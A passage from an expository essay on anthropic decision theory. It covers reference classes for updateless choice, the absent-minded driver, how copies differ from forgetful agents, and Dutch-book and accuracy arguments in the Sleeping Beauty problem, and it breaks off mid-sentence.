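Bostrom still considers some of these results deeply counterintuitive. In another of his examples, Quantum Joe is alone in the cosmos and builds a device with a 10 percent chance of displaying a zero. Any other digit will trigger the creation of ten thousand clones. By the same reasoning, Joe should be about 99.9 percent confident of a zero, although he knows that the physical chance is 10 percent. Bostrom proposes avoiding such results by allowing some problems to use a narrower class than all observers. Adam then doesn't have to reason as though he might have been one of his descendants.

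Unlike Leong's problem, which came from a class so narrow that it changed with the choice, Adam's comes from a class so wide that it includes people who could never mistake themselves for him. If Adam and Eve used the ordinary probabilities, the scheme would look foolish, because it would not change the deer's chances and would lead to a child, and so to expulsion from Eden, 9,999 times out of 10,000.

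### Fixing the class by ancestry

Defenders of updateless choice want to average over a class that the agent's choice can't alter. One commenter argued from reflective consistency that if you might one day be stranded in the desert and could rewrite the way you decide, you would make yourself someone who pays. Leong asked which people we should average over under this argument. They might be everyone who was once in an identical situation, everyone in an equivalent one, such as waking in a green room instead of a red one, or everyone regardless of their history.

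The commenter then suggested a definition under which two agents belong to the same class if they have a common ancestor or perfectly cooperative goals. Membership also passes along chains, so if Ann belongs with Carol and Carol with Bob, Ann belongs with Bob. A hitchhiker in town belongs with his earlier self in the desert, and all the clones in the Catastrophe Button belong together, whether they wake in town or on the plain. The definition determines whose decisions to treat as linked, and the commenter left the weighting of their payoffs as a separate input.

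Leong objected that the chains might include almost everyone. In an infinite universe, somebody probably has exactly Ann's experiences for a while, then forgets them and has Bob's. Ann and Bob would each belong with this person, and so with each other, though neither is a copy of the other. An updateless agent also considers possibilities that never occur, so even in a finite universe, a tiny probability that such a person exists might be enough to link Ann and Bob.

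The commenter replied that the common ancestor has to be certain. Leong answered that this makes the class too fragile. In Counterfactual Mugging, there is some chance that you are a Boltzmann brain with false memories of hearing about the coin. Such a brain would have no ancestor in common with the people who really saw the coin land, so you can't be certain that you belong with them, and under the commenter's rule you shouldn't pay.

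The commenter then accepted that updateless choice applies only when there is one reference class, just as ordinary expected utility theory applies only under certain conditions. With several classes, the commenter said, the problem belongs to game theory. Leong answered that the conditions of expected utility theory are well known, but that he had not seen this limit on updateless choice stated anywhere else.

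The ten sleepers' problem can be treated as a game. If each of the others presses button 2 with probability $q$, then planning to press button 1 is worth $-1/10$, and planning to press button 2 is worth $1/10-9q/10$. These are equal when $q=2/9$. If everyone uses that probability, each expects $-0.1$ and nobody can gain by changing his plan alone. But this calculation holds the other people's choices fixed while one person changes his own. Semi-clones can't change their choices separately, and they would do slightly better if they all pressed button 2 with probability $1/9$. So treating the problem as a game doesn't settle how selfish agents should choose if they know that they will choose alike.

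### Whether there has to be a best choice

Leong considered giving up personal identity. If you had no more reason to care about your own future than about anyone else's, you could maximise the total or average welfare of everybody, and it wouldn't matter which of them was you. He thought this would be too radical a change for most people.

He instead leaned tentatively towards the view that "best decision" has a meaning only if the reference class is fixed. On that view, the imperfect Hitchhiker would have no correct answer, and updateless decision theory would need significant changes.

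The condition seems stricter than necessary. In Dilution Genie, the larger sum is better both for the original alone and, if we count not existing as zero, for the whole group of a million. A choice can therefore be best even though it changes who is counted, as long as every group you might end up in would rank the options the same way. In Evil Genie and the imperfect Hitchhiker, the groups rank them differently.

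Even in the Hitchhiker problem, there may be a natural fixed class to count, which is everyone who was stranded. If one treatment for a fatal illness saved every patient but left a scar, and another saved one patient in a hundred and left no scar, nobody would prefer the second because its survivors look better. Patients who die are still patients, so their deaths count against the treatment. Likewise, the hitchhikers who die in the desert are people who wanted to be rescued, so they should be counted too.

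Unlike the patient, who chooses while he is still in danger, the hitchhiker chooses when he is safe in town and can say that the desert no longer concerns him. Whether it should still affect his choice is the dispute between updateless choice and counting only one's present situation. This dispute would arise even with a single hitchhiker and no doubt about who he was.

The clones in the genie puzzles raise a difficulty that the sleepers and hitchhikers don't, because they exist only if you make a particular choice. To put them in a fixed class, we have to give them a payoff under the option that leaves them uncreated. Leong's rules use zero, which is a substantive judgement. Suppose that each person's life in Dilution Genie is worth $v$ dollars to him apart from the prize. Counting all million possible people, the larger sum is better when

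$$1{,}000{,}000v+2{,}000{,}000>v+10,$$

which means when $v$ is above about −$2. If life is worth less than that, the same rule says to take the $10, so the choice depends on how good it is to be a clone as well as on the prizes.

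## One forgetful person compared with several copies

The genie's clones are awkward to count because they exist only if you choose a particular option. A forgetful person doesn't raise this difficulty, because he exists whatever he chooses. He may face the same decision twice without knowing it, but he is one person with one bank account. A few years before Elga's paper on Sleeping Beauty, game theorists argued about how such a person should choose, and people who write about copies often borrow their results. Borrowing them is safe only if it makes no difference that copies are several people, who may have several bank accounts.

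In game theory, a decision problem has imperfect recall if the player forgets something she knew or did. Absentmindedness is the special case in which she can't tell whether she has already faced the decision in front of her.

### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway with two exits. Taking the first exit is worth 0 to him. The second exit leads home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. So he can't plan to pass the first and take the second. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced this example in an earlier paper and defend it against a symposium of replies in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997).

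If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the matter to chance. Let $p$ be the probability that he continues at any exit he comes to. He takes the second exit with probability $p(1-p)$ and passes both with probability $p^2$, so the trip is worth

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. (The square appears because he uses the same probability twice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, state the general equivalence: choosing well under imperfect recall amounts to maximising a polynomial in the probabilities of one's actions, and one can build a problem with imperfect recall to match any such polynomial.)

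### Second thoughts at an exit

He sets out with this plan and reaches an exit. In 900 such trips he would reach the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times. If he counts visits to exits as a thirder counts wakings, his credence that he is at the first exit is 900/1,500, or 3/5.

He now wonders whether 2/3 is still the best probability for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth $4p-3p^2$. If he is at the second, it is worth $4-3p$, because he has already got past the first. So he maximises

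$$\tfrac35(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac25(4-3p),$$

and the answer is $p=1/3$. By this calculation, changing his mind raises the value of the trip from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit earns only 1 per trip on average. He has also learned nothing on the road that he didn't foresee in the bar.

The calculation combines a new policy with a credence that depends on the old one. A driver who continues only a third of the time seldom reaches the second exit, so his credence in being at the first should be 3/4. If he puts 3/4 into the formula, he gets $p=1/2$, which changes the credence again. The revisions converge on $p=4/9$, which means exiting with probability 5/9. Lipman, a contributor to the symposium, derived the same rule for a driver who assumes that his current choice will also govern any later exit. The rule's expected payoff is about 1.19, still less than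 that of the original plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit should expect to reason the same way at the other, but his present decision determines only what he does at the exit where he is. So he treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed at 2/3 and compares two acts.

| Act at this exit | Value at the first exit (credence 3/5) | Value at the second exit (credence 2/5) | Expected value |
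|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Continuing at the first exit is worth 2 because he will then take the second exit a third of the time and drive past it otherwise. Exiting and continuing have equal expected utility, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other probability makes them equal. If he expected always to continue, he would prefer to exit now. If he expected always to exit, he would know that he was at the first exit and prefer to continue.

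This answer assumes he can randomise. Piccione and Rubinstein think the puzzle is strongest when he can't. His best plan is then never to exit, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2. If he acts on this, he leaves at the first exit and gets nothing.

### Why the trip seems worth more on the road

Even a driver who keeps to the plan values the trip at 4/3 while in the bar and at 1.6 on reaching an exit. Both figures are correct averages. Here is what happens in 900 trips.

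| Outcome | Trips | Payoff per trip | Exits reached per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first exit | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the second exit | 200 | 4 | 2 |
| Drives past both | 400 | 1 | 2 |

The trips bring in 1,200 altogether, or 4/3 each. To find the average at an exit, we count a trip's final payoff once for each exit he reaches. This gives 2 × 800 + 2 × 400 = 2,400 over 1,500 exits, or 1.6. The second average is higher because it counts every trip that earns anything twice and every worthless trip only once.

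In the terms used for copies, 4/3 is the world average and 1.6 is the pooled average, with the driver's visits to exits in place of people. The double counting from the calculator bet also occurs here, within a single life. There is only one driver, and he receives each payoff once, so the difference between the two figures is not an extra payoff to him.

His beliefs would change even if he had no decision to make. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) consider a passenger in a car that takes each exit with probability 1/2. A passenger who finds himself at an exit and counts visits, like a thirder in Sleeping Beauty, lowers his probability that the car takes the first exit from 1/2 to 1/3. They conclude that absentmindedness can change probabilities without new information.

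The gap between the two values can affect what he does. Grove and Halpern, as summarised by Piccione and Rubinstein, observed that once the driver was at an exit, he would refuse 4/3 to give up the trip, although he thought it a fair price in the bar. Suppose that someone waits at each exit and offers him 1.50 in place of the rest of the trip. In the bar he would gladly commit to accepting. On the road, if he expects to refuse such offers, he values the trip at 1.60 and refuses. If he expects to accept them, he knows he must be at the first exit, where the trip is worth 4/3, and he accepts. He therefore does whichever he expects to do, though accepting is better. Aumann and colleagues, as quoted by Piccione and Rubinstein, grant that the driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage, so their method doesn't guarantee that he will follow the better policy.

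Grove and Halpern also described a way of weighting the exits that makes the trip worth 4/3 on the road as well. It divides each trip's probability equally among the exits on its route, as a halfer divides the probability of tails between Monday and Tuesday. But the driver then has credence 2/3 that he is at the first exit, and half of this belongs to trips that end there. If he learned that he was at the first exit, he would therefore expect to take it with probability 1/2, although the device he is about to use will make him take it with probability 1/3. Similarly, a halfer who learns that it is Monday gives heads a probability of 2/3, even if the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed.

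A driver might instead keep the thirder's weights and look for the probability that makes the average at an exit as high as possible. For each $p$ this average is $2(4p-3p^2)/(1+p)$, which peaks at about $p=0.53$. That is how an evidential decision theorist with SIA credences would choose. Compared with the plan, he earns less money, but he also reaches fewer exits, and the average goes up. Splitting the credit for a trip among the exits it passes doesn't restore the plan here, because it halves the formula without moving the peak. (In the green rooms it worked because the expected number of deciders didn't depend on the act.)

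| How he chooses | Probability of continuing | What a trip then earns on average |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Decides only for this exit, with the other held at 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Maximises the average at an exit | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Decides for both exits, revising his credence until it fits | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Decides for both exits, with his credence held at 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |

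### Whether he controls the next exit

Piccione and Rubinstein don't think anyone has shown that the second row is the only reasonable way to think at an exit. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that changing his mind now is a single event and no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. Evidential decision theorists make the same point about copies.

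They also describe a driver who really can control what he does at the next exit. A computer program calculates the rational probability of continuing, and at each exit it prompts him to type Y to follow its answer or N to reject it. If he types N, he erases the program and replaces it with one that will continue with some other fixed probability at this exit and any later one. Suppose the program's probability is 2/3 and the replacement's is 1/3. If he thinks that he typed Y at any earlier exit, then N is worth 1.8 to him and Y only 1.6, so it seems he should reject the rational answer.

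But the prompt changes the problem, because it makes new plans available. A driver who has typed N sees no more prompts, so what he does at the second exit can now depend on what he did at the first. Suppose that he plans to type N a quarter of the time. Typing N at the first exit makes the trip worth 1. If he types Y there, he gets to the second exit with probability 2/3, and the program asks again. At that point N is worth 3 and Y is worth 2. The whole plan is worth

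$$\tfrac14\times 1+\tfrac34\times\tfrac23\left(\tfrac14\times 3+\tfrac34\times 2\right)=1.375,$$

which is more than the 4/3 he gets by always typing Y. A man in the bar who knew about the prompts would therefore want to type N sometimes. Piccione and Rubinstein's test doesn't show that thinking at an exit conflicts with good planning, since the best plan has changed too.

They are still right that the description of the road doesn't settle what the driver can control. They conclude that several analyses of the problem are reasonable and that formal theory can only clarify the logic of each. That seems too modest, because all the drivers in the table want money and some of them predictably get less of it than others.

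### Credences that lead back to the plan

The agreement between the plan and the single-exit calculation is no accident. Imagine that the driver slightly raises his probability of continuing at both exits. At the first exit, continuing gains him $4-3p$ compared with exiting. At the second, which he reaches with probability $p$, continuing costs him 3. The combined effect is

$$(4-3p)-3p=4-6p,$$

the derivative of $4p-3p^2$. SIA gives the exits credences of $1/(1+p)$ and $p/(1+p)$, so it weights the two effects in the same proportions. A causal decision theorist with these credences, who considers only the exit in front of him, therefore values continuing over exiting at $(4-6p)/(1+p)$. This is zero exactly where the derivative is.

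Piccione and Rubinstein proved in their original paper that when all the decisions belong to the same agent in the same situation, the best policy ex ante is always ratifiable for a causal decision theorist who uses SIA. This means that if she expects to follow the policy everywhere else, no other act looks better to her at her current decision.

Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer ask in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* how far this result extends to agents who face predictors or people who think like them. They begin with Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers you an opaque box and a transparent one containing $1,000. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box. Causal decision theorists usually take both, because their choice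 can't change what is already in the box. But if the predictor works by simulating you, you may be the simulation, and then your choice does determine whether the predictor puts the money in the box. If you assign a credence of 1/2 to each possibility, the expected payoff is $499,500 higher for taking only the opaque box than for taking both.

The exact credence matters when the predictor is less reliable. Suppose it tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random after heads, and runs a simulation of you after tails. Its predictions are then 75 percent accurate, and the problem has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with one decision after heads and two after tails. SIA gives credence 1/3 to being the simulation, while a halfer gives it 1/4. The best policy ex ante is to leave the transparent box if it contains less than $500,000. A causal decision theorist with SIA credences has the same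 threshold, since $\tfrac13\times 1{,}000{,}000=\tfrac23\times 500{,}000$. One with halfer credences would start taking both boxes at about $333,000.

Other people's choices may depend on yours in less convenient ways. In the paper's main example, Dorothea is in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora wakes twice, with no memory of the first waking at the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability $p$, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability $\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3$. Theodora would behave the same way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking and followed the majority five times out of six. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should have a credence of 1/7 that she is the real one. With this credence, causal decision theory endorses the best policy,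 which is to cooperate about 88 percent of the time.

Cooper and her co-authors prove that a fixed number of simulations can model someone's behaviour only if that behaviour is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. Their more general method requires only that the behaviour be differentiable, meaning that it changes at a definite rate as the agent's policy changes. The method gives each predictor or twin a weight at least high enough to reflect how sharply its behaviour responds to the agent's. The agent's credence in being at a given decision point is proportional to this weight times the expected number of times that point occurs. She also supposes that if she is the twin, her act shifts the twin's probabilities instead of becoming the twin's act.

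With such beliefs, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that no small change would improve, judging by the slope of the ex ante value. The best policy is always ratifiable, but others may be too. Dorothea could also ratify never cooperating, or cooperating about 36 percent of the time, which is her worst policy. So the theorem removes the conflict between causal decision theory and the best plan, but it doesn't guarantee that a causal decision theorist will find that plan.

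It is also doubtful whether these credences are beliefs about who one is, because different permissible weights can endorse the same policy. In a second version of the twins' problem, where no finite set of simulations reproduces Theodora's behaviour, one such choice of weights gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3 in being herself and another gives her 1/6. The method also allows her to suspect that she is Theodora even when the twins are wearing shoes of different colours and she can see her own. A causal decision theorist who wants to follow the best plan can use numbers like these in her calculations, but it is hard to see them as what she actually believes about who she is.

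Two of the theorem's conditions are essential. One is that the agent and her simulations randomise independently. Suppose that you may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated you and put $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If you and the simulation randomise independently, the best policy is to choose a box at random, which gains you 50 cents on average. If your choices always match, any box you take is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But if you expect to take neither, you expect one of the boxes in front of you to contain $3, so picking one at random is worth 50 cents on average if you are the real agent. If you are the simulation, your choice doesn't affect the payoff, because the real agent takes nothing. So if you have any credence in being the real agent, you will want to take a box.

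The other condition is continuity, which means that a tiny change in the agent's policy can't make somebody else's behaviour jump. When this condition fails, there is a problem whose only best policy causal decision theory can't endorse under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. Beliefs are "reasonable" here if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, regards its own act as making the same act by that copy more likely, and gives no credence to situations that can't arise.

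The theorems also assume that every possible course of events ends in a single utility, which is the same whoever the agent turns out to be, and this assumption matters more for copies.

### Whether a duplicate is a second player

An argument from game theory for distinguishing forgetful people from duplicates uses information sets, which are collections of decision points that a player can't tell apart. A problem is absentminded if one point in an information set lies on the path to another. The original Sleeping Beauty problem is absentminded because Monday after tails leads to Tuesday after tails, and Beauty can't tell them apart.

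In the duplicating version, the original wakes on Monday and, if the coin lands tails, a duplicate wakes on Tuesday. The usual definition assigns each information set to a single player. Reusing the same diagram with the duplicate's name beside the Tuesday waking would violate this definition, because the information set would contain wakings of two different players. We can respect the definition by using two trees.

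| | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is the original | Player 1 wakes on Monday | Player 1 wakes on Monday, player 2 on Tuesday |
| Player 2 is the original | Player 2 wakes on Monday | Player 2 wakes on Monday, player 1 on Tuesday |

Player 1 has three possible wakings that she can't tell apart, and so does player 2. Nobody wakes twice, so no path leads from one of a player's wakings to another, and the problem doesn't involve absentmindedness. It still involves imperfect recall, because whichever player is the original knew on Sunday which tree she was in but no longer knows on Monday.

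If this model is right, a thirder about Sleeping Beauty needn't be a thirder about duplicates. Halfers split a world's probability among the wakings that one person can't tell apart, while thirders give each of those wakings the full probability. In this model no player has two wakings on the same path, so both rules give the same result. That result depends on how we weight the paths. If all four have equal weight, player 1 gives heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, because she can rule out the path on which she never wakes. Other weights can keep heads at 1/2. Extra duplicates need not make her more confident of tails. She could give a third of her credence to each of her Monday wakings and spread the remaining third over all the wakings at which she would be a duplicate, however many there are.

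The argument against letting two players share an information set is that much of the rest of game theory depends on the definition that rules this out. Anyone who changed it would also have to redefine absentmindedness, imperfect recall and equilibrium, and would need a reason beyond this one puzzle. And if duplicates do require new definitions while forgetful people don't, the two cases already differ in that respect.

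But game theorists framed the definition for players who know which player they are, and copies don't. A woman who wakes in the duplicating experiment wonders whether this is the original's waking or the duplicate's. An information set containing both wakings describes her uncertainty directly. The two trees instead represent it as uncertainty about which numbered player has which role, but nothing in the experiment corresponds to the numbers. No coin toss decides whether player 1 is the original, and swapping the numbers would change no physical fact. The path on which player 1 never wakes resembles the world that contains only Snow White, which a physically selfish Beauty ignores. So choosing weights for the trees raises the same questions about identity that divided Armstrong's two kinds of selfish agent, and Gao would say that these weights have no basis.

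Separate players also have more freedom than copies do. Gilboa, in another reply that Piccione and Rubinstein discuss, replaced the absent-minded driver with two agents, either of whom may be the one to reach the first exit. If they use the same strategy, their equilibrium matches the driver's plan. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues comes first, and the other then takes the exit for home, so the trip is worth 2 on average. The forgetful driver can't do this, because he doesn't know which agent's strategy to follow. Two copies who wake in the same state and decide in the same way can't do it either, so in this respect they are like one forgetful person, although by the definitions they are two players.

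### One payoff or several

Whether the driver's plan carries over to copies depends on who gets the money. Suppose a man drives to the first exit. If he continues, a machine puts a duplicate of him at the second exit, with the same memories and the same uncertainty, and the duplicate decides how the trip ends. If the payoff goes to a cause they both support, its expected value is still $4p-3p^2$, so the calculations above apply and the copies should continue with probability 2/3.

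If each copy receives the full payoff of the trip, the payoffs that were counted twice are now actually paid twice. In 900 trips, 1,500 copies face an exit and receive 2,400 in total, so 1.6 is now the average amount each copy receives. A selfish copy who decides only for his own exit still faces the same problem as the driver, because he gains or loses exactly what the driver would, so he can still follow the plan.

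Now suppose that only the person who makes the last decision gets paid. The original gets nothing whether he exits or continues. If he continues, his duplicate gets 4 for exiting or 1 for continuing. Someone who expected to be copied and wanted his successors to earn as much as possible in total would still continue with probability 2/3. But a selfish copy at an exit reasons that if he is the original, his choice doesn't affect his own payoff, and if he is the duplicate, exiting pays him 4 instead of 1. So he exits. Since the original reasons the same way, no duplicate is ever made and nobody earns anything.

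Changing the copy's credences would not help. Exiting is better for him unless he is certain that he is the original, and even then he has no selfish reason to continue. Where the theorems apply, some self-locating beliefs allow a causal decision theorist to endorse the best plan, but she has only one payoff at stake. Here there are two payoffs, and a selfish man has no reason to earn money for someone else, whatever he believes about who he is.

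The number of bodies matters less than it seems, because one person can be in a similar position to several copies. Armstrong's Beauty can have several payoffs within one life because she eats her chocolate as soon as she wins it and remembers only one waking. A driver who no longer cared, at the first exit, where he would be ten minutes later would reason like the selfish copies and, like them, end up with nothing.

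## Whether bets and accuracy scores can pick the right average

Some ways the forgetful driver can reason at an exit predictably earn him less than others, which counts against them. Philosophers have tried to settle the Sleeping Beauty problem similarly, by letting Beauty bet on the coin and seeing which credences lose her money. Others have scored her beliefs for accuracy. If one credence did best on these tests, a copy who cares about her own money would know which average to use, since SIA leads her to the pooled average and SSA to the world average.

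### One stake or two

Each time Beauty wakes, she can bet on heads. Each bet loses $10 if the coin landed tails. After tails she wakes twice and loses $20 in all, so over many experiments she breaks even if a bet wins $20 after heads. We would expect those odds from someone who gives heads a credence of 1/3.

Now suppose Beauty still answers at every waking, but the experimenter settles only Monday's bet. She loses just $10 after tails, so she breaks even on average if the bet wins $10 after heads, as we would expect from someone with a credence of 1/2.

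According to samshap, in *samshap's shortform*, *If a tree falls on Sleeping Beauty* became famous for claiming to dissolve the problem on the grounds that the right answer depends only on how the experimenter rewards it. But Beauty can keep the same credence when the payments change. A thirder gives a third of her credence to each possible waking. If only Monday's bet counts, she ignores the possibility that it is Tuesday, and the two Monday wakings are equally likely, so she bets at even odds. A halfer who is an evidential decision theorist can also adjust her bets. If every bet counts, she gives tails a credence of 1/2 but expects to lose $20 in that case, since her other self will bet as she does.

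The table shows how much each kind of Beauty would need to win after heads before she risked $10 on each bet. (The halfers split their credence in tails evenly between the two days.)

| | Every bet counts | Only Monday's bet counts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | $20 | $10 |
| Evidential halfer | $20 | $10 |
| Causal halfer | $10 | $5 |
| Evidential thirder | $40 | $20 |
| Amount at which she breaks even | $20 | $10 |

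Causal thirders and evidential halfers therefore bet alike, as Armstrong observed, so we can't tell from these bets which has the right credence. Causal halfers and evidential thirders get the odds wrong under both payment schemes, so we can't excuse either by saying she had the other scheme in mind.

### Bets that guarantee a loss

A Dutch book is a stricter test, because the agent loses money however the coin lands. She must know how the bookie will behave, or her loss will show only that he deceived her. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, illustrates this with a book that Joseph Halpern proposed against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on heads at even odds. On Monday, she takes a bet that loses $20 after heads and wins $10 after tails, so she ends up $5 poorer either way.

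But if the bookie makes the second offer only on Mondays, a Beauty who knows this can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads is then 1/2, so she refuses. If he also makes the offer on Tuesday after tails, she wins $10 twice and finishes $5 ahead.

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, offers a Dutch book in favour of thirding that avoids this fault. The bookie goes to sleep when Beauty does and wakes under the same arrangement, with no memory of earlier wakings. He can't tell the days apart, so he offers the same bet every time. With 10 cents for the small amount that makes each bet attractive, Beauty's results are:

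| Coin | Bet on Sunday | Bet at each waking | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$14.80 | +$10.10 | −$4.70 |
| Tails | +$15.10 | −$9.90, twice | −$4.70 |

A causal halfer considers only the current bet, so she values Hitchcock's waking bet at 10 cents and accepts. An evidential halfer expects to lose $9.90 twice if the coin lands tails, so she values the bet at −$4.85 and refuses. Briggs's matching book, which DiGiovanni adapted in his defence of updating, guarantees a loss for the evidential thirder instead.

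Briggs proves that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from any Dutch book of this kind. Both accept a bet exactly when

$$\sum_w p(w)\,n(w)\,X(w)>0,$$

where $n(w)$ is the number of indistinguishable wakings in world $w$ and $X(w)$ is the payoff at each. This sum is the total. The proof compares such an agent with an imaginary one who bets only once in each world, for stakes adjusted to the number of wakings. If the bookie could trap the real agent, he could trap the imaginary one too, but an earlier theorem shows that nobody can trap an agent who bets once per world and updates in the usual way. Briggs assumes that Beauty makes the same choice at wakings she can't tell apart, that her acceptance is no evidence about the coin, and that a bet has no side effects.

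### A piece of coloured paper

The evidential halfer's safety is fragile. Briggs describes Michael Titelbaum's variant, in which a friend of Beauty's rolls a die. If the result is odd, he shows her red paper on Monday and, if she wakes on Tuesday, blue paper that day. If it is even, he reverses the colours. Beauty wakes and sees red, which seems irrelevant to the coin.

Briggs's halfer keeps the original probability of each world unless her evidence rules the world out. Before the experiment, the four combinations of coin and die each have a probability of 1/4. Seeing red paper rules out heads with an even roll, because in that world she would see only blue. Three combinations remain, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Seeing blue paper would also have lowered it to 1/3.

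An evidential decision theorist who reasons like this expects the self who sees the other colour to bet as she does, since their situations mirror each other. So she now accepts the waking bet in Briggs's book, as an evidential thirder does, and the coloured paper has made her exploitable. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs a Dutch book from this kind of symmetry and argues that it works against evidential decision theorists whether they are halfers or thirders.

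Any small difference between wakings could have the same effect as the paper. Beauty could toss a coin ten times whenever she woke and look at the sequence, which would almost certainly differ between the two days. Briggs counts this instability in the halfer's credence against the halfer's rule, whatever one thinks about decision theory. A thirder's credence in heads is 1/3 with or without the paper.

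A halfer can keep her credence at 1/2 when she sees the paper by reasoning as though she were a random draw from all the wakings in her world. But she then has to raise her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, and Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, describe a Dutch book against her. On Sunday she bets $15 on tails at even odds. On Monday, after learning the day, she takes a bet that wins $10 after heads and loses $20 after tails, which is fair at a credence of 2/3. She loses $5 in total however the coin lands.

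The bookie makes each of these offers only once, so causal and evidential decision theorists both accept them and lose money. In Dai's 1997 example, the experimenter profits from the same jump in credence, but only on average. A double halfer, whose credence stays at 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, refuses the second bet and so avoids the loss.

### Whether the loser has the wrong beliefs

Even a fair Dutch book may not show that its victim has the wrong credence. Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When betting odds and credences come apart*, object that Hitchcock assumes Beauty's credences should match her fair betting odds. If someone offers you an even bet on a fair coin but will double the stake whenever you are about to lose, you should refuse, even though you still think heads and tails are equally likely. Beauty's waking bets are similar because she places twice as many if the coin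 landed tails.

Bovens and Rabinowicz connect the dispute with a Dutch book against a group of three rational players who receive white and black hats at random. Each player sees the others' hats but not her own. The chance that all three hats match is 1/4, but a player who sees two matching hats should raise her probability for this to 1/2. All three players see two matching hats if the hats all match, and exactly one does otherwise.

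If everyone who sees a matching pair bets $10 at even odds that all the hats match, the group wins $30 a quarter of the time and loses $10 otherwise, so it breaks even. If the bookie accepts only one bet per game, the group loses $5 on average. The credence of 1/2 is correct in both cases, but the results differ because the limit changes how often a player who would bet gets to do so. This difference arises even though no player has lost her memory or been duplicated.

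Draper and Pust were not persuaded by Bradley and Leitgeb, though they had their own doubts about Hitchcock's argument. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* also denies that Beauty's credences and betting odds differ, but argues that a halfer can be exploitable without being irrational. Newcomb's problem suggests how this might be possible. People who take both boxes predictably leave with less money, yet causal decision theorists don't conclude that they misjudged the boxes' contents.

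### Losses from bad coordination

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) shows that Beauty can lose money even when nobody disputes her credences. He is responding to James Shaw, who took his Waking Game as evidence against thirding because a causal thirder ends up with $200 in it, although another policy would have earned her $250 on average.

In Conitzer's example, Beauty wakes on three days whatever happens and presses Left or Right each time. At the end, the experimenter pays her according to how often she pressed Right.

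| Times she pressed Right | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Beauty believes that her other two selves both press the same button. Pressing Right now raises the payment from $200 to $300 if they press Left, and from nothing to $100 if they press Right. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right every time and earns $100, although pressing Left every time would have earned $200. Her credence of 1/3 in each day is plainly correct. She does badly because each of her selves treats the others' choices as fixed.

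Conitzer then adds a biased coin. With a 99 percent chance the game is as before, and with a 1 percent chance each press of Left pays $100. Beauty wakes three times either way, so she should be 99 percent confident that she is in the original game. She presses Right and earns an average of $99. If she were wrongly 99 percent confident that she is in the other game, she would press Left and earn an average of $201.

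Randomising would help Beauty, as it helps the forgetful driver. If she could press Right with a probability of about 15 percent, independently at each waking, the original game would be worth about $221. At that probability, Left and Right also look equally good to her when she wakes, so she has no reason to abandon the plan.

Conitzer removes the coordination problem by considering only what he calls additive games. In these, Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows later, and the effect of each choice on her payment doesn't depend on the others. He proves that a causal thirder always earns the most on average in such games. A thirder's credence in each waking is proportional to the probability of the world it belongs to, and the expected total weights each waking's payment by that same probability.

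A causal halfer can choose the option that earns less on average. Suppose each press of Left pays $3 if the coin landed heads, and each press of Right pays $2 if it landed tails. The halfer expects $1.50 from pressing Left and $1 from pressing Right, and so presses Left. But over the whole experiment, always pressing Left earns $1.50 on average, while always pressing Right earns $2.

Conitzer accepts that halfers may not be persuaded. They can say that once Beauty is awake, she should do what is best by her present beliefs, whether or not it matches the best plan. DiGiovanni defended evidential thirders in much the same way.

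The theorem also measures success by the total payment. This is reasonable for Beauty, since she keeps every payment. But suppose that instead of wakings there are copies, one after heads and two after tails. If they care about the average payment within each world, Left is worth $1.50 and Right is worth $1, so the halfer chooses correctly. The causal thirder does better on Conitzer's test only if we have already decided to add up the copies' payments.

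### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

Perhaps we can avoid money altogether. Kierland and Monton suggested in 2005 that Beauty should choose the credence that makes her beliefs as accurate as possible. They used the Brier score, a common way to measure inaccuracy by squaring the distance between a credence and the truth. If Beauty's credence in heads is $x$, her penalty is $(1-x)^2$ after heads and $x^2$ after tails. In ordinary cases, a person minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she really believes.

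After tails, though, Beauty holds the same inaccurate belief twice. If we add the penalties, then apart from a factor of 1/2 she wants to minimise

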